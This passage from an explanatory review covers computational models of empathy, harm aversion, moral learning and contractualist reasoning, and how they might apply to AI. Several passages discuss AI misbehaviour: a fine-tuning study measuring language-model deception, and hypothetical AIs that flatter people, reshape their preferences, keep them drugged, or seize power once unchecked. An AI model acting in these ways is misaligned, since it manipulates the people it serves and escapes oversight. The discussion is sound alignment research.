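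The network's connections can form by association, without backpropagation, so it does well on the first test of biological plausibility. Agents with more empathy were more willing to interrupt their own tasks to help, in line with psychological findings on people. But the researchers also built the priority of altruism over self-interest into the feedback the agent learns from, so empathy alone does not explain its self-sacrifice.

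A second project from the group, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), separates the motives more clearly. Its task comes from a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang breaks a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It gets no points from the environment for rescuing anyone or for leaving the vats intact.

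The agent can fall into a vat itself and learn from experience how bad that is. It also practises in imagination with randomly chosen rewards to learn how useful each situation is for achieving things in general. From these estimates it calculates a penalty for damage and, by putting itself in the other's place, a reward for improving the other's situation. The table shows how often it rescued the trapped person.

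| Rewards during training | Vat on the direct route (%) | Vat off the direct route (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Goal and damage penalty | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Goal and empathy | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| All three | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The goal-only agent broke the vat because the vat was in its way, though the first column alone could make the agent look kind. The penalty alone made the agent avoid damaging property, but the agent was then no help to the person inside. With all three rewards, the agent also left 99.2 per cent of vats intact in a similar world where nobody was trapped. In the hardest world, where a careless rescue also broke an empty vat, the penalty made no clear difference. The agent left 52 per cent of vats intact with it and 56 per cent without it.

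Researchers have also tried to bring empathy of a kind to language models. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes a method of fine-tuning that runs a model twice, once on a prompt about itself and once on a matching prompt about someone else. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

D(A_self, A_other)

the difference between the model's internal activity in the two runs. The researchers applied it to three models and used a text scenario to measure how often each one deceived. The idea is that a model that represents others as it represents itself should be less inclined to mislead them.

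Deception is easier to measure than concern for others, but a model can be honest with people and still be indifferent to them. The method could also remove too much of the difference between self and other. An agent needs to distinguish its own knowledge from other people's to pass a false-belief task, so a model in which the difference was zero would have lost part of its theory of mind. If later training rewarded the model for telling itself apart from others, the overlap might fade, just as the newcomer's sympathy would if her predictors kept learning.

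### How such drives go wrong

Sympathy for a suffering friend is unpleasant, so people have a reason to stop feeling it as well as a reason to help. *Social drives 1* lists several ways to avoid the feeling. The newcomer could look away from her colleague, or look at the burn and not at his face. She could decide that he is a nuisance who deserved it, that he doesn't matter, or that the burn can't hurt that much. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval partly counteracts this avoidance, because people admire compassion and like to think of themselves as compassionate.

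Empathy also favours relatives and members of one's own group, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge can interfere with fair decisions. Some partiality is useful, since an agent that helps everyone equally is easy to exploit. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that give gifts to others but adjust their empathy to the relationships they have learned, so that they can cooperate without being exploited. However, an agent that can reduce its empathy for cheats can presumably also reduce it for strangers.

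Anyone who cares about other people's feelings can be manipulated by a display of feeling. In Yoshida and Man's world, the partner's expression always reflects its energy, so this can't happen, but people can exaggerate. An agent rewarded for other people's apparent happiness could also exploit that reward. A powerful AI motivated only by sympathy might keep everyone permanently drugged. It might also make the milder mistake of assuming that people enjoy whatever it would enjoy in their place.

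The desire for approval has its own problems. An agent that wants people to be pleased with it now has a reason to flatter them, and one that wants them to be pleased eventually has a reason to change what pleases them. People also flatter others, especially those they find important. Byrnes, for example, says he feels an unusually strong urge to please the famous people he admires.

### Should an AI have human social drives?

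In notes published in July 2026, Byrnes took up this question for the possible brain-like AI that prompted his research. He argues that sympathy would be unsafe alone, as would the drive behind pride and respect for other people's wishes, but that each could restrain the other. Pride and respect would keep the AI from forcing happiness on people, while sympathy would give it a reason to care how their lives go.

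Programmers could copy only part of the circuit, using ordinary face and speech recognition in place of the innate detectors and fixing the friend–enemy variable at a positive value to leave out spite. But an AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others, because the circuit infers other people's feelings with predictors trained on the agent's own.

Byrnes would prefer an AI that takes pride in working out the truth and telling people about it, even when they don't want to hear it. He doubts that programmers could produce this by making the AI want the approval of some honest person, because it is easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest. He would instead start by giving the AI an innate dislike of confusion. It should then come to admire people who clear up confusion, and want to be like them.

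His main worry is that human decency may depend on a slight chance of getting caught, which a very powerful AI would not face. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being found out. He notices that the thought bothers him even when the other person wouldn't mind, while openly annoying someone with the truth hardly bothers him. He concludes that pride can be independent of fear, but won't automatically be. He expects the plan to fail but likes the alternatives even less. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he had already denied that giving an AI a desire for approval would definitely solve the problem.

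One critic questioned whether the people Byrnes has in mind are motivated by truth. If they choose their topics and arguments partly to gain status, without realising it, an AI with their love of truth but not their desire for status might behave quite differently. Byrnes answered that people sometimes defend a principle when they expect everyone to scorn them for it, which is easier to explain by pride than by a desire for status. But in his own theory, pride comes from other people's approval, so removing the desire for approval could still weaken the honesty he wants to keep.

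Another critic preferred a strongly risk-averse AI, which would choose a small, guaranteed reward for cooperating over a gamble on seizing power. This would work whatever else the AI wanted. Byrnes replied that such offers matter only while people control the AI's resources, because an AI that can act freely in the world can take what it wants without much risk.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI can do without human drives and have quite alien motives, as long as those motives lead to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation it actually meets. It concedes that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other motives permit. Byrnes sees a practical advantage in human-like drives because people have long experience of how such drives fail. That experience is most useful for failures such as flattery and looking away, and least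 useful when the agent is far more powerful than anyone around it.

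## How do learned values produce moral choices?

An agent that shares other people's feelings has a reason not to hurt them, but it still has to weigh that reason against what it would gain by doing so. Many neuroscientists treat this as an ordinary choice between options of different value. *Neurocomputational mechanisms engaged in moral choices and moral learning* (Qu, Bénistant and Dreher, 2022) divides the process into five steps. A person works out the options and what is at stake, gives each option a value, picks one (usually by the softmax rule), assesses the outcome, and uses any prediction error to revise the earlier steps. Choosing what to have for lunch involves the same steps, and a moral choice differs mainly in that the values also take into account harm to other people.

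### The price of a stranger's pain

The psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues have a formula for such values. It covers offers of money in exchange for painful electric shocks:

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Δm is the extra money the chooser would receive, Δs is the number of extra shocks somebody would get, and κ is the chooser's harm aversion, which ranges from 0 to 1. If κ is 0, she would accept any number of shocks for a profit. As κ approaches 1, she would give up more and more money to prevent a single shock.

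Suppose the offer is £5 for 4 extra shocks. If κ is 0.6, the offer is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.4, so she refuses. If κ is 0.4, it is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 4 = +1.4, so she accepts. Her minimum price per shock is κ/(1 − κ) pounds, which is £1.50 in the first case and 67p in the second. The softmax rule makes these choices probabilistic. With a choice sensitivity of 1, she would accept 40 per cent of the time in the first case and 80 per cent in the second.

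*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) tested the model on 175 volunteers who had taken either a drug or a placebo. The researchers first found a shock level that each person felt was mildly painful but tolerable. Each volunteer then made 172 choices that traded money for themselves against shocks to either themselves or an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the researchers carried it out. Neither the stranger nor the experimenters could find out who had chosen what. The model, which also let losses count for more than gains, predicted about 85 per cent of the choices.

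People set κ higher for the stranger's pain than for their own. One placebo group valued avoiding a shock at the equivalent of 35p for themselves and 44p for the stranger. The same researchers had found this gap a year earlier, in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports it in an online version with imaginary shocks, where people chose the less painful option 46 per cent of the time for a stranger and 37 per cent for themselves.

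Citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin, raised the prices to 60p and 73p. Because both prices rose, serotonin seems to affect how people weigh harm in general rather than their concern for others. Levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, removed the gap between the prices for self and stranger, though this effect was weaker.

*Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* replicated the finding that κ is higher for strangers than for oneself, but also found that people were unwilling to harm themselves for somebody else's benefit. The higher κ therefore does not mean that people care more about strangers than about themselves. They seem to object to profiting from another person's pain more than they value that person's comfort.

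Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, point out that κ is only an exchange rate between money and pain. It could be higher for strangers because their pain counts for more, or because money earned by hurting them counts for less. Brain scans supported the second explanation. The larger this difference in a person's κ, the weaker the response to money earned by hurting strangers in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in valuing rewards. No region's response to pain predicted the difference.

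A later result fits this explanation. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, participants traded shocks against monetary losses instead of gains, and the gap nearly disappeared. They could not profit from the shocks, so they had no ill-gotten money to discount. The hormone oxytocin restored the gap and made participants more inclined to see the task as one of harming others. So κ is not a fixed trait, and an agent that measured someone's κ in one setting could not safely assume the same value in another.

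Crockett and colleagues had suggested instead that the gap arises because people don't know how bad a shock feels to a stranger, so they err on the side of caution. In line with this, people with larger gaps took longer to decide for others. But uncertainty about the stranger's pain should matter just as much when money is being lost, so it can't easily explain the later result.

### Working out how much somebody else cares

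If people choose by this formula, an observer can use it to infer their character from their choices, as in inverse planning. Suppose she thinks a man's κ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and she sees him accept £5 for giving someone 4 extra shocks. He would accept with probability 0.8 if his κ is 0.4, and with probability 0.4 if it is 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the probability that his κ is 0.4 rises from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67.

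Yu and colleagues describe experiments in which participants predicted the choices of two agents and saw after each prediction whether they were right. The "good" agent demanded more than five times as much money per shock as the "bad" one. In simplified form, the model that the researchers fitted to these predictions is

μ ← μ + σδ

where μ is the participant's estimate of the agent's κ, δ is the prediction error and σ is the uncertainty of the estimate. In the ordinary value update, the learning rate stays the same. Here the same error changes an uncertain estimate more than a confident one. An error that would lower μ from 0.5 to 0.4 at first might lower it only to 0.48 once the participant had seen a lot of the agent. The model explained 87 per cent of the variation in predictions in the laboratory and 76 per cent online, and it did better than a model with a fixed rate.

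Participants were less certain about the bad agent than the good one, and changed their minds about the bad agent more readily. They showed no such difference when they judged the basketball scoring of skilled and unskilled players. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* reports a proposal that bad behaviour makes observers feel threatened, which loosens their beliefs. They can then notice quickly if the person gets worse, but can also resume cooperating if the person improves. The difference in certainty was much smaller among 20 people with borderline personality disorder, according to *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder*.

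People also weigh shocks and money when they assign blame. Yu and colleagues report that blame rose with the pain an agent caused and fell with the profit he made, as if a large profit partly excused him. Participants whose own κ for others was high gave more weight to the pain and less to the profit, which suggests that choosing and judging share some of their computation. This may also explain hypocrisy, because people value other people's profits less than their own and so should see a profit as a weaker excuse for someone else than for themselves.

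### Trolleys and stored values

The formula doesn't specify how a person comes to find an action bad. In 2013, Fiery Cushman and Crockett each proposed two routes to that judgment, corresponding to model-free and model-based choice. In the model-free route, hitting or pushing people has brought punishment and distress since childhood, so the act itself acquires a low stored value. Concern for outcomes comes from planning, which is the model-based route.

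The proposal offers an explanation for a well-known puzzle. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers. In one version, you can flip a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one worker. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Either action would kill one person and save five, but *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* reports that people are much less likely to approve of pushing the man.

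Suppose the two routes combine as

V = ωV_MB + (1 − ω)V_MF

where V_MB is the value from planning, V_MF is the stored value and ω is the weight on planning. Planning gives both acts a value of 4, for five lives saved and one lost. Flipping switches has no bad history, so its stored value is 0, while that of pushing people might be −6. With ω at 0.5, flipping the switch is worth 2 and pushing the man is worth −1. Someone with ω at 0.7 would value the push at 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 and might approve of it.

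Joshua Greene had already explained the puzzle as a conflict between an automatic emotional aversion and a deliberate count of lives, in which people need self-control to act on the count. Cushman and Crockett specified what each process computes. Their version also explains why many people find it distressing to shoot someone with a fake gun. Planning predicts that nobody will get hurt, but shooting people still has a low stored value.

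One difficulty is that hardly anybody has pushed a man off a footbridge, so the stored value must come from a broader category of acts, which the theory needs to specify. Cutting someone is normally harmful, so a surgeon whose stored value belongs to "cutting someone" would hesitate to operate unless she had separately learned the category "cutting someone during an operation". People also distinguish the two trolley cases for reasons that this account leaves out, such as a rule against using a person as a means.

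### Learning which choices hurt people

*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge et al., 2020) tested whether people plan less when somebody else will suffer. On each trial, a participant chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its own coloured zone about 70 per cent of the time and to the other picture's zone about 30 per cent of the time. In the zone, the participant chose a box that did or didn't deliver a shock, either to herself or to a stranger.

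Suppose picture A usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to yellow and the stranger gets a shock. A model-free learner avoids A next time because a shock followed it. A model-based learner knows that B usually leads to yellow, so she picks A again. The 36 people in the analysis used both strategies. The average weight on the model-based strategy was 0.55 when the shocks were for themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. Either strategy alone would have led to the same number of shocks in this task.

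Lockwood and colleagues report that participants relied more on model-free learning only after hurting the stranger, when they were quicker to switch pictures. After a painless outcome, they treated self and stranger alike, and they took equally long over both kinds of decision. These results count against the explanation that participants simply paid less attention or put less effort into planning for a stranger, though the researchers accept that they don't rule out every other explanation.

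A newer study, *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (Huang, Du and Zhen, 2026), supports the critic. In it, 92 people chose spaceships to earn points that became money for themselves or for a future participant. Planning earned more in this game. The weight on planning was 0.37 when participants chose for themselves and 0.24 when they chose for the other person, while the weight on stored values stayed the same. Participants also updated stored values more slowly for the other person. Those who cared more about others' interests had smaller gaps in planning, as one would expect if the gap reflected effort. Huang and colleagues also cite a study by Navidi and colleagues that found no difference in planning when the other person was in the room evaluating the participant's performance.

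The studies suggest that people often plan less for an anonymous stranger, but it is less clear that they have a special tendency to learn about harm in a model-free way. Huang's participants were earning rewards, so the effort of planning might explain their results, while a special response to harm might explain Lockwood's. A single experiment with both shocks and rewards, in which planning sometimes improved the outcome, could distinguish these explanations.

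Lockwood and colleagues also compared participants' learning with their moral judgments. People who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several were more model-free when learning for the stranger (a correlation of 0.37), as the theory predicts. Participants also judged 23 harmful acts that varied in how much suffering they caused and how unpleasant they would be to perform. The theory links sensitivity to suffering with planning, but people whose judgments followed the suffering more closely showed stronger signs of model-free learning. The researchers point out that model-free learning responds directly to recent outcomes, which could explain this. If so, caring about outcomes does not reliably indicate that a person plans.

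The task is also only an indirect test of the trolley explanation. People had not already learned to associate its pictures with harm, so it measured how they learn new values, not whether they had already learned a value for pushing someone.

The 2025 lifespan review by Lockwood and colleagues links the two kinds of learning to age. Model-based learning increases through adolescence and declines in old age, and attention to other people's intentions follows a similar course. In one bargaining game, a proposer offers to keep eight of ten coins. Players of all ages tend to reject this offer if the proposer could have chosen an equal split. If the only alternative was another eight–two split, older adolescents accept the offer more often than children do, because the proposer had no fairer option. Adults over 65, like children, give more weight to outcomes than to intentions.

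The review describes the change in adolescence as a shift from model-free, outcome-based decisions to model-based ones. "Outcome" here means something that has already happened, such as the broken cup a child is angry about. In the trolley explanation, concern for outcomes comes from planning, and the outcomes are predicted, as when a person compares five deaths with one. The two accounts therefore need not conflict. The age pattern is only loose evidence for either claim, because theory of mind changes over the same years and many of the studies compare different people of different ages. At the time of the review, nobody had given older adults the money-and-shocks task.

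### Accidents and failed attempts

Someone deciding whether to accept £5 for four shocks knows her own intentions, so the harm-aversion formula can leave them out. A person judging someone else has to infer that person's intentions. *Moral reasoning* (Tsoi and Young, 2018) uses the example of a story in which Grace puts a white powder in a friend's coffee.

| | The powder is poison | The powder is sugar |
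|---|---|---|
| Grace thinks it is poison | intentional harm | failed attempt |
| Grace thinks it is sugar | accident | harmless act |

Adults judge a failed attempt to harm someone more harshly than an accident that causes harm. A formula that included only outcomes, such as shocks and money, would rate the accident as worse. Adults often consider a failed attempt just as wrong as a successful one, but outcomes matter more when they decide on punishment.

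Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding (2016), in *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, propose that people evaluate an action in two ways. They react to the victim's distress by blaming whoever caused it, and they use theory of mind to infer what that person intended. The two evaluations agree when the harm is intentional. When an attempt to harm fails, there is no victim, so the judgment depends on intention. When the harm is accidental, the evaluations conflict, and the observer needs self-control to suppress the impulse to blame.

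The proposal predicts that mental load will make people harsher about accidents, and an experiment by Buon and others supports this. Adults judged people who had caused harm on purpose or by accident, some of them while repeating a stream of speech aloud. Those repeating speech could still work out that accidental harm was unintended, but unlike the other participants, they didn't excuse it. Theory of mind was therefore not enough, since participants also had to use the intention they had inferred. The task occupied both language and self-control, so the experiment doesn't show whether occupying one or the other made the judgments harsher.

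Children's judgments change in the order the proposal predicts. In one story, a boy leaves a cupcake in a paper bag and his friend throws the bag away, thinking it is rubbish. Tsoi and Young report that three- and four-year-olds tend to blame the friend, even though children begin to pass false-belief tasks at about that age. By five, children condemn failed attempts fairly well, but they don't reliably excuse accidents until they are between seven and nine. Younger children do better when the story makes the intention very obvious or the damage less noticeable, so they may understand what an accident is but have trouble applying the concept.

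Studies of people with impairments provide further evidence that judging intentions requires several abilities. Autistic adults without intellectual disability judged accidents more harshly than other adults, which fits a difficulty with theory of mind. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were unusually lenient about failed attempts but judged accidents normally. They could evidently take an innocent intention into account, so a general problem with theory of mind would not explain their leniency. They may have understood the harmful intention but not reacted to it emotionally. Buon and colleagues predict that people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder will judge accidents harshly because they have trouble with self-control. Testing this would be useful because their theory of mind is typically intact.

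Some moral judgments, such as those about purity, depend much less on theory of mind. Tsoi and Young describe a study in which people judged giving peanuts to a cousin with an allergy and sleeping with a long-lost sibling. Not knowing about the allergy greatly reduced blame, but not knowing about the family tie made a much smaller difference. Tsoi and Young suggest that norms against harm regulate how people treat one another, while purity norms protect people from contamination, which is just as dangerous when nobody intends it.

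### What brain scans add

Greene and Young (2020) conclude that none of the brain systems behind moral thinking appears to be specifically moral. The central ones represent the value of actions and outcomes, and systems that represent other people's mental states influence them. This is good evidence against a separate system for morality, but it does not show which computations moral and nonmoral thinking share.

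In brain scans from the shock experiments, activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex while people decided whether to profit from a stranger's pain followed how blameworthy other participants had judged such choices to be. Activity was highest when a choice would cause a lot of pain for very little profit, and it was linked to activity in the striatal region that responded weakly to money gained by hurting someone. Yu and colleagues infer that moral norms make selfish options less tempting, so people don't have to resist them. But a link between two regions doesn't establish that one changes the other. The researchers also calculated blame from the shocks and the money, so a region that tracked only the amount of pain relative to the profit might show much the same activity.

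Model-free and model-based learning are even harder to tell apart with brain scans. In the picture task, activity in the ventral striatum tracked prediction errors for both the participant's own shocks and the stranger's, while part of the thalamus responded differently to the two. These were model-free errors, but model-based errors usually correlate with them, and earlier work had found both in the ventral striatum. The evidence that people used two strategies comes from their choices.

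The pattern of activity in the right temporoparietal junction differs between intentional and accidental harms. Disrupting the region provides stronger evidence of its role. When researchers did this with magnetic pulses, people judged failed attempts to harm more leniently, so the region must contribute to such judgments. It might work out what Grace believed, keep that belief in mind, or weigh it against the harmless outcome. Disrupting any of these processes could make people more lenient.

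## How could an agent decide when a rule should give way?

Most people would probably follow a rule against using the blue mug on ordinary days, but make an exception if a colleague was ill and every other mug was dirty. They would also have a fair idea of which other excuses were good enough. An agent with a strong learned aversion to using the mug would leave it on the shelf even for the ill colleague. An agent that only added up harms and benefits would take it whenever somebody else would enjoy it slightly more than its owner.

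Contractualism is a family of moral theories in which right conduct is what the people affected would agree to. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that people rely on shortcuts that give roughly the same result as bargaining with everyone affected, which is usually impractical. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time, information and thinking.

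### What people would agree to

Economists often predict the outcome of a bargain with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the arrangement x with the largest product of gains:

Π Δuᵢ(x)

Here Δuᵢ(x) is how much better off person i would be under x than with no agreement. Suppose two people are dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would gain nothing and so wouldn't agree to it. The product of their gains is largest when each gets five tokens, for gains of $5 and $10.

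In the kitchen example, suppose the ill colleague gains 6 points from a hot drink and the owner loses 0.5 by lending the mug. The owner would want something in return, such as a favour from which he gains t points and the colleague loses t. The product of their net gains, (6 − t)(t − 0.5), is largest when t is 3.25, which is a lot to ask of someone who is ill. An owner who cared about the colleague might lend the mug for nothing, and the theory allows for this because people's interests can include the welfare of others.

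The result changes if the whole office bargains in advance over a rule that anyone who is ill may borrow any mug and must wash it afterwards. If each person expects to borrow once a year and lend once a year, each gains 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 points, and nobody needs to pay for a loan.

Levine and colleagues describe two kinds of shortcut. People can imagine a negotiation or reuse the result of an earlier one, and they can settle many cases at once instead of one at a time. Together these give nine methods, from the one that takes the most effort at the top left to the one that takes the least effort at the bottom right.

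| What the agreement covers | Ask the people affected | Imagine their answer | Reuse an earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| This one case | phone the owner | work out what he would say | remember that he lent it last month |
| How much each person's interests count | discuss it with him | ask whether he would feel slighted | give his interests their usual weight |
| A general rule | hold a staff meeting | ask what would happen if everyone did it | leave the blue mug alone |

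Following a rule and weighing up people's welfare are both ways on this list to approximate an agreement, although moral psychologists have usually treated them as rivals, as in the trolley cases. Working out what the owner would say is simulated bargaining, also called virtual bargaining. Doctors do something similar when they operate on an unconscious patient who they presume would consent.

### Choosing how hard to think

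An agent also has to decide which method to use. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give a formula for this in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. In slightly simplified form, the agent picks the method m with the highest value of

E[Π Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m)]

where E means the expected value, xₘ is the arrangement that the method leads to, and C(m) is what it costs in time, computation and trouble to other people. Suppose the newcomer expects a benefit of 0 from following the rule, 5 from imagining the owner's answer and 6 from phoning him on holiday, at costs of 0, 1 and 4. The net values are 0, 4 and 2, so she imagines his answer. If a healthy colleague only wanted a change from white mugs, the benefit of imagining might be 0.2, which is less than the cost, so she would follow the rule.

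The formula's result depends on the units because it multiplies gains. If the newcomer measured everything in quarter-points, the costs would rise fourfold to 4 and 16, but the products for two people would rise sixteenfold to 80 and 96. Phoning would then score higher, 80 to 76, even though the situation was the same. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to express the idea, and a builder would need a version without this flaw.

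People presumably don't calculate any of this, but they could respond to simple cues. The psychological theory predicts that they will think harder when a situation is unusual or the stakes are high. It also predicts that they will question a rule when they expect to benefit from an exception, so the flexibility that helps the ill colleague can also give them an excuse to act in their own interest.

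Knowing what a rule is for makes it easier to judge exceptions. In a coffee shop, someone who received the wrong drink may go straight to the counter, but someone in a hurry may not. Both would benefit equally from skipping the queue, but a queue shares out waiting as well as coffee, and the first customer has already waited. Levine and colleagues propose that people infer such purposes by running their model of agreement in reverse, much as inverse planning infers a goal from an action. In the kitchen, if the owner keeps his mug to himself because he catches colds easily, someone who is ill should be the last to borrow it.

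### Blue houses, fishing hooks and queues

Several experiments, reviewed in *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025), suggest that people do consider what others would agree to. In one story, a stranger offers someone a large sum, such as $1 million, to paint a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour is away. Many participants thought it acceptable to break the rule about other people's property if the neighbour got a big enough share of the money. They were less likely to accept this if the neighbour was unreasonable and unlikely to agree. They also thought it better to compensate the neighbour than to give the money to charity, which a simple concern for total welfare would not explain.

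A follow-up by Trujillo and others varied the stakes. About a third of participants switched between following the rule and simulating a bargain, as the resource-rational theory predicts. Another third always followed the rule, and the rest always simulated a bargain. The theory may therefore be a better description of what people could do than of what each person does. Le Pargneux adds that participants may have thought of a fair split without imagining offers and counter-offers.

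Even preschool children seem to understand that agreement can release someone from a duty. Three- and five-year-olds agreed to play a game with a puppet, which later stopped playing. They protested least when the puppet had asked permission and waited for them to say yes.

Asking "What if everyone did that?" is a different shortcut, known as universalisation. The literal question would make it wrong to become a dentist, since a society of dentists would collapse. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) propose in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* that people really ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Leaving out a term for a general leaning towards yes or no, their model is

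P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ))))

U(0) is how well things go if nobody does the act, U(nᵢ) is how well they go if everyone who wants to do it does so, and τ is how strongly the difference affects the judgment. With τ at 1, an act that would leave people 2 points worse off has a 12 per cent chance of being judged acceptable.

In the main experiment, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. Up to two people could use it safely, but if more than seven did, the fish would die out. In both versions of the story, John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so he would do no harm. When the others had no interest in the hook, 76 per cent of participants thought it acceptable for John to use it. When the others all wanted to use it but held back to protect the fish, 44 per cent thought so.

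Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a norm, so a second experiment kept the restraint the same and changed only whether widespread use of the hook would harm the fish. When it would not, 93 per cent accepted John's use of the hook, compared with 51 per cent when it would. In a third experiment, John ran tour boats and would have lost nothing if the fish disappeared, yet participants still judged him by what would happen to the fishermen.

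These results are good evidence that some people universalise, but many don't. When 350 people judged the story with different numbers of interested fishermen, 55 per cent always accepted John's choice and 18 per cent always rejected it. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish would die out. Another 350 participants were excluded for failing questions about the story. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a similar but weak effect. They each heard two stories about different acts, such as taking a stone from a path. In one story nobody else wanted to do the same, and in the other everybody did. Of the 180 children who judged both, 26 accepted only the act nobody else wanted to do, as predicted, and 11 accepted only the other.

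Le Pargneux also describes a study by Edmond Awad and others on skipping a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. Participants rated how acceptable this was in various circumstances and answered questions about the consequences, including what would happen if people could always skip the queue for the same reason. The worse they expected the results of that to be, the less acceptable they found skipping the queue, and no other question had a stronger negative correlation with acceptability. However, participants who already disapproved of skipping the queue might have predicted worse results for that reason.

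In the kitchen example, an agent can use universalisation to distinguish two excuses for borrowing the mug that look alike to the owner. He would seldom be without it if everyone felt free to borrow it when ill, but he would hardly ever have it if everyone felt free to borrow it whenever they liked the colour.

### Learned weights and ranked norms

An agent could also handle conflicts by learning how much each person's welfare should count. In 2017 Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that children do this by watching other people's choices. Their model extends inverse planning to infer how much weight people give to family, friends and strangers, and the general principles behind these weights. With these principles, the learner can use a few observations to make decisions about people it has never met. The learner then moves its own weights towards those of the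 people it values.

A learner like this could decide to lend the mug because the ill colleague's need outweighs the owner's inconvenience. But the weights people use also depend on their roles. Levine and colleagues give the example of a kindergarten teacher who puts his pupils first at work and his parents first on holiday. They think agreements explain this better than weights do, because the duty he took on to his pupils applies only at work. A learner could also acquire separate weights for each setting, but it would need examples from each, and it would learn its community's favouritism as well as its kindness.

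A simpler method is to rank the norms. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) use it in *MoralityGym*, a set of 98 simulated dilemmas based on the trolley problem. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher one has the weight

w = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in compliance that matters. With β at 0.01, the second norm has a weight of 200 and a third would have 20,200. A tiny improvement on a higher norm therefore outweighs everything below it.

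In one dilemma, an agent can let a trolley kill five people, divert it so that it kills three, or push a bystander in front of it so that only he dies. Suppose the higher-ranked norm forbids pushing people and the lower-ranked one is to minimise deaths. On a scale from 0 to 1, diverting the trolley scores 0.997, doing nothing 0.995 and pushing 0.004. Diverting correctly comes first, but the two lives it saves add only 0.002 to the score. If the norms swap ranks, pushing scores 0.796, diverting 0.403 and doing nothing 0.005.

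Rosen and colleagues tested several reinforcement learning methods, and the table shows some of the average scores.

| Dilemma | Task reward only | Limit on moral cost | Moral cost subtracted from reward | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever; minimise deaths | 0.037 | 0.890 | 0.935 | 0.297 |
| Complex lever problem; minimise deaths | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 | 0.051 |
| Lever or push; avoid direct harm first | 0.413 | 0.704 | 0.931 | 0.467 |
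| The same with self-sacrifice possible | 0.192 | 0.849 | 0.996 | 0.955 |

Agents trained only to reach their destination did badly, often worse than agents that moved at random. Those that lost reward for breaking norms did best, but the researchers had set the penalties according to the ranking of the norms, so the scores don't show that these agents could work out which norm should come first. The random agent's score of 0.955 is also a reason to be cautious about the measure, since that agent presumably seldom pushed anyone and so avoided the worst offence without trying to.

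A strict ranking of norms would not work in the kitchen example. If helping people always came above respecting their property, the newcomer would take the mug just to make a healthy colleague slightly happier, and if property always came first, she would leave it even when someone seriously ill needed it. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent dilemmas between norms of equal force. The mug poses a further difficulty because which norm matters more depends on how much is at stake.

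### What moral computation costs

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, ask why moral problems take so much computation in the first place. They measure a problem's breadth, b, by counting the parties an agent considers and the relationships between them. Its depth, H, is the number of steps ahead that the agent follows the consequences. In their basic model, the cost is

αb + βbHᵖ

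where α is the cost of representing each item, β is the cost of following it forward, and p is at least 1. Suppose all three are 1 and the agent can afford 60 units. With a breadth of 6 it can look 9 steps ahead, but with a breadth of 20 it can look only 2 steps ahead.

Their main example is an online community with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can punish only the extremists or the connector as well. Punishing all three seems better when the moderator looks two steps ahead (−0.088 against −0.297), but it is worse over the long run (−0.955 against −0.634) because it causes lasting resentment. A moderator that looks far ahead can still make this mistake if it groups the connector with the extremists, because it then can't punish them separately.

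In this framework, ethical theories are different ways to spend a limited budget. A utilitarian agent considers many parties in moderate depth, while a contractualist agent considers a few in great depth and judges an action by how it affects whoever fares worst. Rules save effort by ruling out some actions before the agent compares the rest. Kanwal and colleagues describe these matches as schematic and haven't tested them on people. In resource-rational contractualism, Levine and colleagues treat adding up welfare as one way to approximate an agreement. Kanwal and colleagues reverse this by starting from a fixed measure of how well things go overall and treating contractualist reasoning as one way to approximate it. The two theories can support the same shortcut but differ on when it has given the wrong answer, as they would if all ten tokens went to the second person.

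### Building such reasoning into AI

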